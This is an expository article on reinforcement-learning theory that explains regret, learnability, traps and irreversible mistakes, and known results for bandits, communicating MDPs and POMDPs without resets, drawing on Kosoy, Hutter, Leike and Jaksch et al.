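# What learnability guarantees about the behaviour of agents in general environments

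## What are regret and learnability, and why study them without episodes or resets?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. The agent chooses an action, observes what happens, and uses what it has seen so far to choose again. It doesn't know beforehand how its world works, so it has to try things out, and it may do badly while it does. Learning theory, the mathematical side of the subject, measures this loss as regret, the gap between how well the agent does and how well the best strategy for the same world would have done. A collection of possible worlds is learnable if some way of acting makes the gap vanish in every one of them as the agent's life gets longer.

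Much of the theory deals with agents that periodically start over, as a chess program does at the beginning of each game. An agent whose environment never resets is harder to analyse, because some of its mistakes may be permanent.

### Actions, observations and losses

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) starts with the example of a bird in front of three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, either seeds fall out of a feeder or nothing happens. Hidden machinery sets the chance of seeds for each lever, and the bird wants to eat well.

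Time runs in turns, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. On each turn the agent takes an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, for instance "lever 1, no seeds; lever 3, seeds". An *environment* is a rule that takes a history and a new action and gives a probability for each possible observation. These probabilities may depend on the whole history. For example, a lever could give seeds for certain if the bird's last visit was to a different lever, and half the time otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action.

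A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. That probability is the product, over all turns, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation. Suppose levers 1, 2 and 3 give seeds with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If the bird tosses a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2 on its first turn, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

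A loss function gives each turn a number between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), computed from the history. The bird's loss is 0 when seeds fall and 1 when they don't. This restricts what the agent can want, because the loss depends only on what the agent does and observes. Vanessa Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent may well value things it does not directly observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. The standard theory cannot directly express such values.

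### Discounting

Over an endless life almost any policy piles up infinite loss, and it is no use comparing one infinity with another. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each turn counts less than the turn before. If ℓ(t) is the loss on turn t, the normalised discounted loss of a whole life is

L(γ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ ℓ(t), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

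The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the total weight 1. An agent that suffers the worst loss on every turn scores 1, and one that never suffers a loss scores 0.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is also a rough length of life, which learning theorists call the horizon. At γ = 0.9999, it is 10,000 turns. Later turns still count, but progressively less: turn 10,000 has about 37% of the weight of turn 0, and turn 100,000 has less than 0.005%. The discount can represent mortality, since a bird that survives each turn with probability γ, and cannot know when it will die, has good reason to weight its future meals this way. A lower γ also makes the agent less farsighted, so a famished bird with a low γ may settle on the first lever that gives food and never discover a better one.

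### Regret

Averaging L(γ) over all the histories that a policy π and an environment e can produce gives the policy's expected loss, E(π, e, γ). Its expected regret is

Reg(π, e, γ) = E(π, e, γ) − min E(π′, e, γ),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′. Some policy always attains this minimum, and it need not randomise. The proof rests on the discount: turns far in the future hardly count, so finitely many choices almost settle the total.

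With the levers at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the best policy is to stay on lever 1, for an expected loss of 0.2. A bird that stays on lever 3 has an expected loss of 0.7 and so a regret of 0.5, however long it lives. Another bird tries the levers in rotation, 300 times each, and then stays on whichever did best. During the 900 trial turns, its average loss per turn is 0.27 higher than the best policy's. Its regret is about 0.023 with a horizon of 10,000 turns and about 0.00024 with a horizon of a million.

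The bird does not know which environment it is in. Its *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of environments it has to be ready for. A *prior* assigns a probability to each environment in H, and the *Bayesian regret* of a policy is its expected regret averaged with those probabilities. The *Bayes-optimal* policy minimizes this average. It also minimizes the average loss, because regret is loss minus the best achievable loss in each environment, which is the same whatever the agent does. The prior can also be used to combine the environments into a single mixed environment, in which the chances of the next observation shift as Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. The Bayes-optimal policy is the optimal policy for this mixture.

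However, Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be small even when regret under one hypothesis is large. For example, suppose that under hypothesis A, lever 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.3, and that under hypothesis B these probabilities are swapped. If the prior puts 90% on A, the policy "always lever 1" has a Bayesian regret of only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. But if B is true, the agent pulls the worse lever for its whole life, and its regret is 0.5, the highest possible.

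### Learnability

The definition of learnability therefore concerns each environment separately. A hypothesis class H is learnable if there is a family of policies πᵧ, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment e in H

lim Reg(πᵧ, e, γ) = 0 as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, the agent's life grows longer and any fixed amount of exploration takes up a smaller share of it. The first n turns carry a total weight of 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n(1 − γ). So even if the agent suffers the worst possible loss on each of 1,000 turns of pure experiment, it loses at most about 10% of the value of a life of 10,000 turns, and 0.1% for a life of a million. If it can then tell which environment it is in, it can act almost perfectly for nearly all of its life. This assumes that the experiments did no lasting harm. A class may fail to be learnable if an environment in it contains a *trap*, an action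 that permanently forfeits a fixed share of lifetime value.

The formula does not specify a rate of convergence, so regret may fall quickly in one environment and very slowly in another. Whether this matters is disputed. No member of the family has to be optimal in any environment.

Many papers state the same idea without normalising. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) writes that an agent is usually said to learn an environment if its regret grows sublinearly in the planning horizon. The total excess loss may grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the length of the agent's life. Kosoy proves a bound that grows as the three-quarter power of the horizon. Ignoring constants, this allows 1,000 turns' worth of excess loss in a life of 10,000 turns (10%) and about 32,000 in a life of a million (about 3%).

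### Policies that know their horizon

The definition lets the agent use a different policy for each γ, so the agent can plan for its particular horizon. Learning theorists call a policy *anytime* if it is the same for every horizon.

For the bird, the difference is mostly one of convenience. If two levers give a reward with probability 0.52 and 0.50, a bird that tries each 300 times and then commits to one will choose the worse lever about three times in ten. A longer life doesn't correct that choice, so with a fixed trial period regret levels off above zero. A bird that knows γ can lengthen the trial period with its horizon, say to 1,000 tries of each lever in a life of a million turns. A bird that doesn't know γ can get the same result in the limit if it never stops exploring but does so more and more rarely.

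In other environments no such substitute exists. For example, a builder loses 1 on every turn spent raising a dam, and can flood the valley at any point, after which no further building is possible. If the builder floods it after k turns of work, the loss on every later turn is 1/(k + 1). The builder knows all of this, so there is nothing to learn. For a horizon of N turns, flooding after about √N turns gives an average loss per turn of roughly 2/√N, which is 2% when N is 10,000 and 0.2% when it is a million. The family of policies "flood after √N turns" thus has regret tending to 0 as N grows. No anytime policy achieves this. The average loss of a policy that floods after 100 turns tends to 1/101 as N grows, and that of a policy that never floods is 1. Randomising the moment of flooding gives an average of such losses, which is also above zero.

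By the definition above, any class with a single member is learnable, including the class that contains only the dam, because the family can consist of the best policy for each γ. The definition lets the policy depend on γ, so *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the longer name "non-anytime learnable". Kosoy's 2019 algorithm is also non-anytime. It divides the agent's life into intervals whose length has to grow as the fourth root of the horizon.

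### Episodes, resets and the way back

In *episodic* learning, time is divided into episodes. A program learning Go, for example, starts each game with an empty board, so its mistakes in one game don't damage its position in the next. Kosoy points out that "episodic" covers two different setups. In some work, the world returns to its starting state after each episode. In other work, the world carries on and only the scoring restarts. Each episode's score compares the agent with a policy that plays that episode as well as possible, given everything the agent did in earlier episodes.

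Under this second kind of scoring, an agent can have low regret despite a disastrous mistake. Suppose a robot breaks its only arm in the first of 1,000 episodes and can do nothing useful from then on. No policy could do better with a broken arm, so episodes 2 to 1,000 add no regret, and the average over all the episodes is at most 0.001. But the robot has lost nearly everything compared with a policy that kept the arm intact. According to Kosoy, algorithms built to have low regret of this second kind over sufficiently general classes of environments enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

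In the loose sense common in this field, an environment is *ergodic* if the agent can always find its own way back, so nobody needs to reset it. Someone who learns a new city by taking different streets to work will waste a few mornings, but can walk home from any of those streets. An environment is non-ergodic if it allows an irreversible step, such as jumping off a cliff, the example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Probability theorists use "ergodic" more strictly, for a property of long-run frequencies. The more exact term for a world in which some policy leads from any state to any other is *communicating*.

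This condition is much stronger than requiring that the agent can reach every state from its starting point. The cliff meets only the weaker condition, because the agent can get from the top to the foot but not back up. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes the weaker condition, which loses no generality because one can delete the states that the agent could never reach.

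Without episodes, we can't assume that someone else will restore the world or that earlier damage won't count against the agent's score. If we also give up ergodicity, we can't assume that the agent can repair the damage itself. The commuter has no episodes but can recover from a mistake, while the Go program often can't recover from a bad move but gets a new board. A machine that learned surgery on living patients could count on neither a reset nor recovery. Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and the control of an expensive spaceship as cases for doing without both assumptions. The argument applies only where training in simulation is unreliable, because with a faithful enough simulator the machine could make its fatal mistakes there and start again.

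### Where the question comes from

Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents for use in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its central proposal is to define an intelligent agent as one with guaranteed low regret across a suitably broad class of environments. The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, meaning that it does as well as possible on average over that prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that we only ever observe one universe, and an agent that is optimal on average need not be optimal in any particular environment.

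Kosoy also ties such guarantees to the meaning of learning. In Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging on the best behaviour for that hypothesis. Kosoy also argues from evolution. Humans evolved to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, which Kosoy takes as a hint that some guarantee across environments underlies intelligence. This is only a hint, because rocket designers can't rely on one lifetime's trial and error alone, and much of their ability must come from what earlier generations wrote down.

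Regret is a single number for an agent's whole life, so agents that behave very differently can have the same regret. For example, an agent with a regret of 0.001 over a million turns could have behaved as badly as possible for about a thousand of them. David Matolcsi's essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which the LessWrong topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* dates to 28 February 2023, discusses how much guarantees of this kind tell us about behaviour. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework whose hypotheses may describe only part of the world. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, it developed from Kosoy's agenda.

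## Why can no agent be guaranteed to do well in every environment?

An agent stands in front of two buttons, X and Y. One leads forever to heaven, where the loss is 0 on every turn, and the other forever to hell, where it is 1 on every turn. The agent has no evidence about whether its environment is *X-heaven*, where X leads to heaven, or *Y-heaven*, where Y does. Marcus Hutter used this example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Leike (2016) uses it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to show that no agent can learn every environment.

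### A regret of at least one half

In each environment the best policy presses the right button and has a loss of 0, so any other policy's regret is simply its expected loss. Suppose a policy presses X first with probability p. In X-heaven it goes to hell with probability 1 − p, and a life in hell has a normalised loss of 1. In Y-heaven it goes to hell with probability p. So

regret in X-heaven = 1 − p, and regret in Y-heaven = p.

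The two add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1/2 in both, and no policy has a better worst case.

The discount factor γ doesn't appear in these formulas. If an agent loses the same amount on every turn, its normalised total loss is the same at every horizon, so a longer life doesn't reduce it. The pair is learnable only if p and 1 − p both tend to 0 as γ tends to 1, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

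After one turn, the agent knows for certain from its first loss, 0 or 1, which environment it is in, but by then nothing it does makes any difference. The bird with the three levers, by contrast, could spend 900 turns finding out about its environment and still have nearly all of a long life to use what it learned.

A cautious third option doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a button Z always leads to a place where the loss is 0.1 for ever. An agent that always presses Z has a regret of 0.1 in both environments, because regret compares it with an agent in heaven. No policy has a lower worst case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the general dilemma, which is that an agent can't neglect an untried action because it could lead to paradise, but can't risk it either because it could lead to disaster.

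The bound gets worse with more choices. Suppose the agent must choose correctly between two buttons ten times in a row, one wrong press leads to hell, and each of the 1,024 possible sequences is the right one in some environment. Any policy's chance of avoiding hell, averaged over the 1,024 environments, is 1/1,024. So if the horizon is long, its regret in at least one of them is about 0.999. Longer sequences bring the worst-case regret as close to 1 as we like.

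### From two environments to all computable ones

If a family of policies learns a class, it also learns every subset of that class, since the definition requires vanishing regret in each environment separately. A class that contains both X-heaven and Y-heaven is therefore not learnable. A few lines of code can simulate either, so the class of all computable environments contains both and is not learnable.

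Much smaller classes fail for the same reason. X-heaven and Y-heaven each need only three states: the start, heaven and hell. Both are therefore *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, and even the class of all three-state MDPs is too large to learn.

The result is less obvious than it may look, because the corresponding claim about prediction is false. Consider a program that has to guess the next bit of a sequence, again and again, when all it knows is that some computable rule generates the bits. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, which weights every possible rule by its simplicity, does well whatever the rule. If the best possible predictor makes E errors, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a bound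 of

H + √(4EH + H²)

on the expected number of extra errors. Here H is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, plus a constant. For a deterministic rule with a 100-bit program, E is 0 and the bound comes to roughly 140 errors in an endless sequence, ignoring the constant.

Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents can depend on the environment's complexity alone, as the bound for predictors does. X-heaven and Y-heaven are about as simple as environments get, and an agent still can't do well in both. An agent's choice can determine everything that happens to it afterwards, whereas a predictor's wrong guess loses it one point and doesn't change the next bit.

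### What makes an action a trap

An action is a trap if the lowest loss the agent can still achieve is higher after taking it than after acting otherwise, and the difference does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows to infinity. Kosoy uses this comparison to define safe actions in MDPs with finitely many states, where the limits always exist, but uses "trap" for the bad state rather than the action.

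An action can be irreversible without being a trap. An agent can't leave heaven either, but it is no worse off for pressing the button that leads there. And if the universe eventually runs down whatever the agent does, that doesn't make any action a trap, because no alternative would have prevented it.

The definition draws a sharp line only in the limit. Imagine a cell in which the loss is 1 on every turn. On each turn the door opens with a probability of one in a million, and outside the loss is 0 for ever. Walking into the cell is not a trap, since a long enough life makes the stay negligible. But the share of lifetime value that the agent can expect to lose depends heavily on its horizon:

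| Horizon in turns | Share of lifetime value lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 1% |

By contrast, an action that adds 0.001 to the loss on every later turn is a trap by definition, although it takes away only 0.1% of lifetime value at any horizon. An agent that expects to live for 10,000 turns should worry far more about the cell. At a fixed γ, then, being a trap is a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how much of the agent's value an action destroys.

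In Kosoy's analysis, the normalised loss from a mistake that isn't fatal is at most about (1 − γ) times a number that depends on the environment. This loss vanishes as γ tends to 1, but the number can be very large. For the cell, it is about a million.

### Unlearnability belongs to classes

Any class with a single member is learnable, as with the dam, even if that member contains traps. A field with a thousand buried mines is learnable if it is the only member of its class, since the best policy for that field is to walk between the mines.

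The agent fails because its hypotheses differ on which action is the trap, and it has no safe way to find out in time. Suppose the buttons only start working on the second turn, and on the first turn a lamp lights up above the correct one. The two environments now form a learnable class, even though both still contain hell.

Our own universe is trivially learnable when taken alone, so asking whether it is learnable is meaningful only once we name the other universes that the agent has to be ready for. These depend on what the agent (or its designer) knows in advance. X-heaven and Y-heaven are each learnable alone but not together, so a designer who wants a learnable class has to leave one of them out. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, because they are mirror images.

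### A coin inside the environment

In a slightly different version of the story, there is only one environment, and a fair coin flip after the agent presses a button determines which button leads to heaven. Every policy, including the best one, has an expected loss of 1/2 and therefore a regret of 0. The class is learnable, and neither button is a trap, since both have the same expected value.

Putting the coin inside the environment leaves the agent no better off. It has the same two buttons and the same lack of evidence, and if it gave X-heaven and Y-heaven a probability of 1/2 each in the original story, it had the same 50% chance of hell. The only change is that regret now compares the agent with someone who knows only that the coin is fair, and who does no better than the agent, whereas with two hypotheses it compared the agent with someone who knows which button is right.

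Regret depends on which part of the agent's uncertainty we treat as ignorance about the environment and which part as chance within it. The mathematics doesn't determine where to draw this line. Zero regret may mean that the agent is safe, or only that no agent in its position could have done better.

Any class of environments becomes learnable in a weak sense if we replace it with the single mixed environment that a prior over the class defines, because the Bayes-optimal policy has zero regret in that mixed environment. AIXI is optimal in this sense for a mixture of all computable environments, although no agent can learn the class of all computable environments itself.

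### Why exploring agents fall into traps

In Kosoy's variant of the two-button example, the danger continues after the first turn. The agent loses nothing as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes b, its loss is 1 from then on. A second environment swaps the two actions. An agent in the first environment that happens to start with a can avoid all loss by continuing to take a.

Many learning algorithms would not keep taking a. A common way to explore is to pick an action at random on a small fraction of turns, say 1%, to find out whether another action is better. With two actions, the agent then takes b with a probability of 0.5% on each turn. On average it falls into the trap after about 200 turns, and its chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 turns is below 1%. With a horizon of 10,000 turns, it can expect to lose about 98% of its lifetime value.

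An agent that explores less and less often can still fall into the trap. If it acts at random with probability 1/t on its t-th turn, its chance of still being out of the trap after 10,000 turns is about 0.6%, and this chance tends to 0. If the probability falls as 1/t² instead, the agent has about a 36% chance of never falling in. But it then explores fewer than two times on average, even if it runs forever, which is far too few to find out which of two unreliable levers is better. Any schedule of blind exploration that is thorough enough for the levers will eventually lead to b.

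An agent that tries b on purpose ends up in the same place as one that tries it at random. Plaut and colleagues observe that most algorithms with proven regret bounds rely, in effect, on trying every possible behaviour. Leike makes the related practical point that reinforcement learning algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, while some mistakes have to be avoided without a single example. People mostly avoid stepping into traffic at the wrong moment without having to learn this by trial, which Leike attributes to reflexes and to what society teaches them.

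### How the standard theory avoids the problem

Theorists usually exclude traps by assumption. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the standard conditions for MDPs are that rewards are bounded and that either the environment resets after each episode or the agent can reach any state from any other. Bounded rewards limit what the agent can lose in a single turn, so only lasting damage can ruin it. Resets or reachability rule out lasting damage. The paper's own model allows a single action to have an infinite expected loss. If that is realistic, even an agent whose choices don't affect later turns can suffer a catastrophe.

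Either of the last two conditions makes the two buttons harmless, since hell then lasts for only one episode or has an exit.

Other researchers leave the trap in place and score the agent only against the best outcome still possible, which is why the robot with the broken arm had low regret. Plaut and colleagues point out that even an agent in hell counts as a success by that measure.

Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent cannot do all its learning in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, because sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after they leave it.

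The bound of one half holds for every policy, including uncomputable ones, so no algorithm can avoid the choice. A theorem that guarantees vanishing regret without resets must either exclude X-heaven or Y-heaven from its class of environments or give the agent another source of knowledge, such as a mentor who knows which button to press.

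## Which classes of environments can be learned?

An agent can learn several standard classes of environments without a mentor. The classes differ in how much an action can change what happens later, and the proofs get harder as that influence grows.

### Bandits

The bird's three levers form a *bandit*, an environment in which the chance of each observation depends only on the action the agent takes on that turn. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Nothing the bird does on one turn affects any later turn, so a bandit contains no traps.

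An agent can learn every bandit by *explore-then-commit*, as the bird did when it tried the levers in rotation. Suppose there are K actions. The agent tries each of them m times and then stays with the one that had the lowest average loss. The trials take Km turns and so cost at most Km(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the average of m tries differs from the true mean by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²). If all K averages are within ε of the truth, the action that the agent commits to is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Adding these up gives

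regret ≤ Km(1 − γ) + 2ε + 2K·exp(−2mε²).

If an agent that knows γ lets m grow as the two-thirds power of its horizon and lets ε shrink a little more slowly than 1/√m, all three terms tend to 0 as the horizon grows. With three levers and a horizon of a million turns, 10,000 tries of each lever and ε = 0.02 give a bound of about 0.07. With a horizon of a billion turns, a million tries of each lever and ε = 0.002 give about 0.009. The bound doesn't depend on the levers' probabilities, so the same bound holds for every bandit with K actions.

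### Communicating Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the agent sees which state it is in, and its action affects both the loss on this turn and the next state. Comparing the average losses of single actions no longer works, because an action with a higher loss now may lead to a better state. But if the MDP is communicating, the agent can experiment without lasting damage, because it can always return to the states it left.

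Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long the way back can be. For each pair of states s and s′, take the policy that gets from s to s′ fastest on average. The *diameter* D is the longest of these average times:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)],

where T(s′ | π, s) is the number of turns an agent needs to reach s′ from s under policy π. In a town full of one-way streets, the diameter is the length of the most awkward trip. An MDP with finitely many states is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

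Explore-then-commit can learn these environments too. An agent that acts at random in a finite communicating MDP will eventually try every action in every state as many times as needed. It can then estimate the MDP, compute the best policy for that estimate and follow it. But random exploration can take an extremely long time to reach a remote state, and it wastes time on actions the agent already knows are bad.

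UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, explores on purpose. It follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, and repeats four steps:

1. From its record so far, the agent estimates the mean reward (1 minus the loss) and the chance of each next state, for every action in every state.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Every MDP within the margins counts as plausible.
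3. Among the plausible MDPs, the agent picks one with nearly the highest achievable average reward, and computes a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has doubled its number of tries of some action in some state. Then it returns to step 1.

Jaksch and colleagues call each round an episode, but the world doesn't reset between rounds.

If the optimistic MDP is roughly correct, the agent earns about as much reward as the best policy would. If the MDP is wrong in a way that affects reward, the agent earns less than it expected, but it does so by trying the actions whose effects it had misjudged, so its estimates of those effects improve and the margins narrow.

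The diameter limits the cost of each misjudgement. In the optimistic MDP, the best total reward from one state exceeds the best total from another by at most D. If the difference were larger, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D turns on average, miss at most one unit of reward on each, and still come out ahead. So an error in the estimated chance of a transition costs at most the size of the error times D. The errors shrink as 1/√n, and their sum over T turns grows only as √T. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total regret over the first T turns is at most

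34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The agent has to know S and A but not D. They also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, and any sufficiently large S, A, D and T, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). No algorithm can therefore avoid growth as √T, or dependence on the diameter, in the worst case. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents a variant, UCRL-V, whose upper bound matches the lower one up to logarithmic factors.

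These bounds count every turn equally, whereas the definition of learnability uses discounting. The two fit together because a discounted total is a weighted average of plain averages. If R(T) is the regret over the first T turns, the normalised discounted regret is at most

(1 − γ)² Σ γᵀ⁻¹ R(T) + D(1 − γ), with the sum running over T = 1, 2, 3, …

The last term covers the difference between the best discounted reward and the best long-run average. When R(T) grows as √T, the whole expression shrinks roughly as √(1 − γ). If the agent sets δ to 1 − γ, the chance of failure also vanishes. The class of communicating MDPs with a given number of states and actions is therefore learnable.

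### When part of the world is out of reach

A class of environments can be learnable even if some of them have infinite diameter, although Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting regret bounds. For example, suppose an agent is in a room with a closed door. Its loss is 0.5 for each turn it works in the room and 1 for each turn it pushes the door. In the next room the loss is 0, and the agent can come back whenever it wants. Each push opens the door with probability q, which the agent doesn't know and which may be 0. If q is 0, the agent can't reach the next room, so the diameter is infinite.

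If such a door is locked, UCRL2 pushes it forever. It compares average rewards over an infinite lifetime, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting through is worth any number of pushes. No finite run of failures rules out a chance that small.

An agent that knows its horizon of N turns can do better by pushing √N times and then going back to work. If the door is locked, this lowers its average reward by about 0.5/√N. If q is above 0, the chance of giving up too early is (1 − q)^√N, which tends to 0 as N grows. So the class is learnable, although one of its environments isn't communicating. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example with the same structure and proves that, without prior knowledge, an algorithm that learns efficiently when the door can open can't keep its regret logarithmic when the door is locked.

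*REGAL* (2012) extends the UCRL2 guarantee to *weakly communicating* MDPs, which can also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, such as a start-up phase. Its bound replaces the diameter with the *bias span*, the largest difference that the starting state can make to an optimal agent's total reward. The bias span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. But the agent needs to know an upper limit on the bias span beforehand, as Jaksch and colleagues point out, or accept a worse bound.

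### Partially observed processes

In a *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. For example, a robot in an office building where every corridor looks the same may not be able to tell which corridor it is in. UCRL2 doesn't work here because it has to count how often it has tried each action in each state.

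If the robot had a reset button, it could try a policy for an hour from the lobby, then return there and try another. Without the button, it can't tell whether one policy did better than another or merely started from a better place. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) shows that the agent can build an approximate reset. The paper assumes only that the POMDP has finitely many states and is *connected*, meaning that from any state some strategy has a positive chance of reaching any other. For a finite POMDP, this is equivalent to being communicating, because an agent that acts at random will then eventually reach every state.

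The reset is a *homing strategy*, which can be as simple as wandering at random. After the robot has wandered for long enough, its probability of being in any given corridor hardly depends on where it started. The robot still doesn't know where it is, but it can compare policies fairly because it starts each trial with nearly the same probability of being in each place.

A plain random walk doesn't always erase the agent's starting point. If the world alternates between two states on every turn, whatever the agent does, then after ten turns the agent is back in the state it started from. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore add fictitious "stay" moves to the random walk. The agent skips these moves, so the number of real moves varies at random, and the agent is equally likely to end up in either state.

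For every connected POMDP there is a number K such that K moves of this kind at least halve the difference between any two starting points, measured as the sum over all states of the differences in probability. Every further K moves at least halve it again, so 10K moves reduce it by a factor of at least a thousand.

The simplest learning algorithm in the paper works in phases t = 1, 2, 3, … In phase t, the agent tests every policy that uses only the last t observations. It runs each policy for t turns, homes, and repeats this often enough to get a reliable average reward. It then exploits the policy with the best average. Since the agent knows only that this policy does well for t turns after a homing, it has to home again after every t turns of exploitation. The share of time spent homing shrinks as log(t)/t. If K is 5, for example, runs of 1,000 turns need about 50 turns of homing each,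 or 5% of the time. Each exploitation phase is also much longer than everything before it and the next round of experiments combined, so the share of time spent on experiments shrinks toward zero too. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the average reward converges to the best possible with probability 1.

Testing every policy takes a long time because the number of policies grows doubly exponentially in t. With two actions and two observations, there are about 2 billion deterministic policies for runs of 5 turns and about 10³⁰⁸ for runs of 10. A second algorithm computes a good policy from estimates of how likely each observation is after each possible history, instead of testing policies one by one. To make these estimates, the agent takes random actions for t turns at a time, homing between runs. The number of trials that Even-Dar and colleagues prescribe still grows as the product of the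 numbers of actions and observations, raised to the power 4t. With two of each, every additional turn of planning multiplies the number of trials by 256, and runs of 5 turns already require about a trillion.

The bound for this second algorithm is exponential in the time the best strategy needs to approach its long-run average. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of hidden states, but K may depend on that number. Suppose two rooms are joined by a separate corridor in each direction, each corridor has 20 forks, and a wrong turn at any fork leads back to the room the robot came from. A robot that knows the way crosses in 20 turns, while one that moves at random needs about 2 million. Until the random robot has had time to cross, it is more likely to be near the room where it started.

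Even-Dar and colleagues think that no algorithm can do much better in general, because even planning in a POMDP that the agent knows completely is very hard. Learning is easier if the agent knows more at the start. In *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, Jafarnia, Jain and Nayyar (2022) study an agent that already knows how observations depend on the hidden state and has to learn only how the state changes. The agent repeatedly draws a model at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model. They show that its regret can grow as slowly as log T.

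### Is the absence of traps enough?

In bandits, communicating MDPs and connected POMDPs, no short run of mistakes causes a lasting loss of value. The class that contains only the minefield lacks this property but is still learnable.

Conversely, a finite class is learnable if none of its environments contains a trap. If at every sufficiently long horizon some policy has low regret under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent can follow the policy for its own horizon. Otherwise, there is some trial horizon at which every policy has substantial regret under at least one remaining hypothesis. The agent then acts optimistically by picking the hypothesis with the lowest achievable loss over the trial horizon and following the best policy for that hypothesis for one trial.

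This trial has to produce evidence. If its results were equally likely under all the hypotheses, the agent's expected loss would be the same under all of them, and no higher than the best achievable loss under each. The policy would then have no regret under any hypothesis, which contradicts the choice of the trial horizon. With finitely many hypotheses, the agent needs only a limited number of such trials, in expectation, before it can act well, and these fit into a number of turns that doesn't depend on γ. As γ tends to 1, the loss from those turns vanishes, and because there are no traps, so does the loss from their after-effects.

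### From finite classes to countable ones

A class is *countable* if we can number its members e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, so that each one eventually appears in the list. The class of all computable environments is countable, since we can list all programs. The following theorem carries learnability over from finite classes to countable ones: *if every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, the whole class is learnable.*

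For the proof, let Hₙ be the set of the first n environments. Each Hₙ is finite, so by assumption some family of policies learns it. Let πₙ,ᵧ be the policy that this family uses at discount factor γ. We build a single family for the whole class by choosing, for each γ, how many environments to prepare for. Let f(γ) be the largest n, up to 1/(1 − γ), for which πₙ,ᵧ has regret below 1/n in every environment in Hₙ. If there is no such n, let f(γ) be 1. At discount factor γ, the agent follows πₙ,ᵧ with n = f(γ).

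We first show that f(γ) grows without limit as γ tends to 1. Fix any n. For each of the first n environments, the regret of πₙ,ᵧ is below 1/n for every γ above some threshold. There are only n thresholds, so there is a largest one. Once γ exceeds it and 1/(1 − γ) is at least n, f(γ) is at least n.

For any environment eₘ in the list and any tolerance ε, f(γ) is larger than both m and 1/ε when γ is close enough to 1. Then eₘ is among the environments the agent has prepared for, and its regret there is below 1/f(γ), which is less than ε. So the regret tends to 0 in every environment in the list, which means the family learns the whole class.

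The proof gives no rate of convergence, because the thresholds may approach 1 as fast as we like. Suppose that in environment eₙ each push opens the door with probability 1 in 10ⁿ. An agent with a horizon of a million turns that gives up after 1,000 pushes does well in e₁ and e₂. In e₄ it will probably give up too early, and its regret is about 0.44. With a longer horizon it also does well in e₄, but it still does badly in e₅ or e₆. The agent eventually does well in any given environment as its horizon grows, but no horizon is long enough for it to do well in all of them.

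The theorem requires every finite subset of the class to be learnable. Checking each environment separately isn't enough, because X-heaven and Y-heaven are each learnable alone but not together. The theorem and the argument about finite classes together show that any countable class of environments without traps is learnable.

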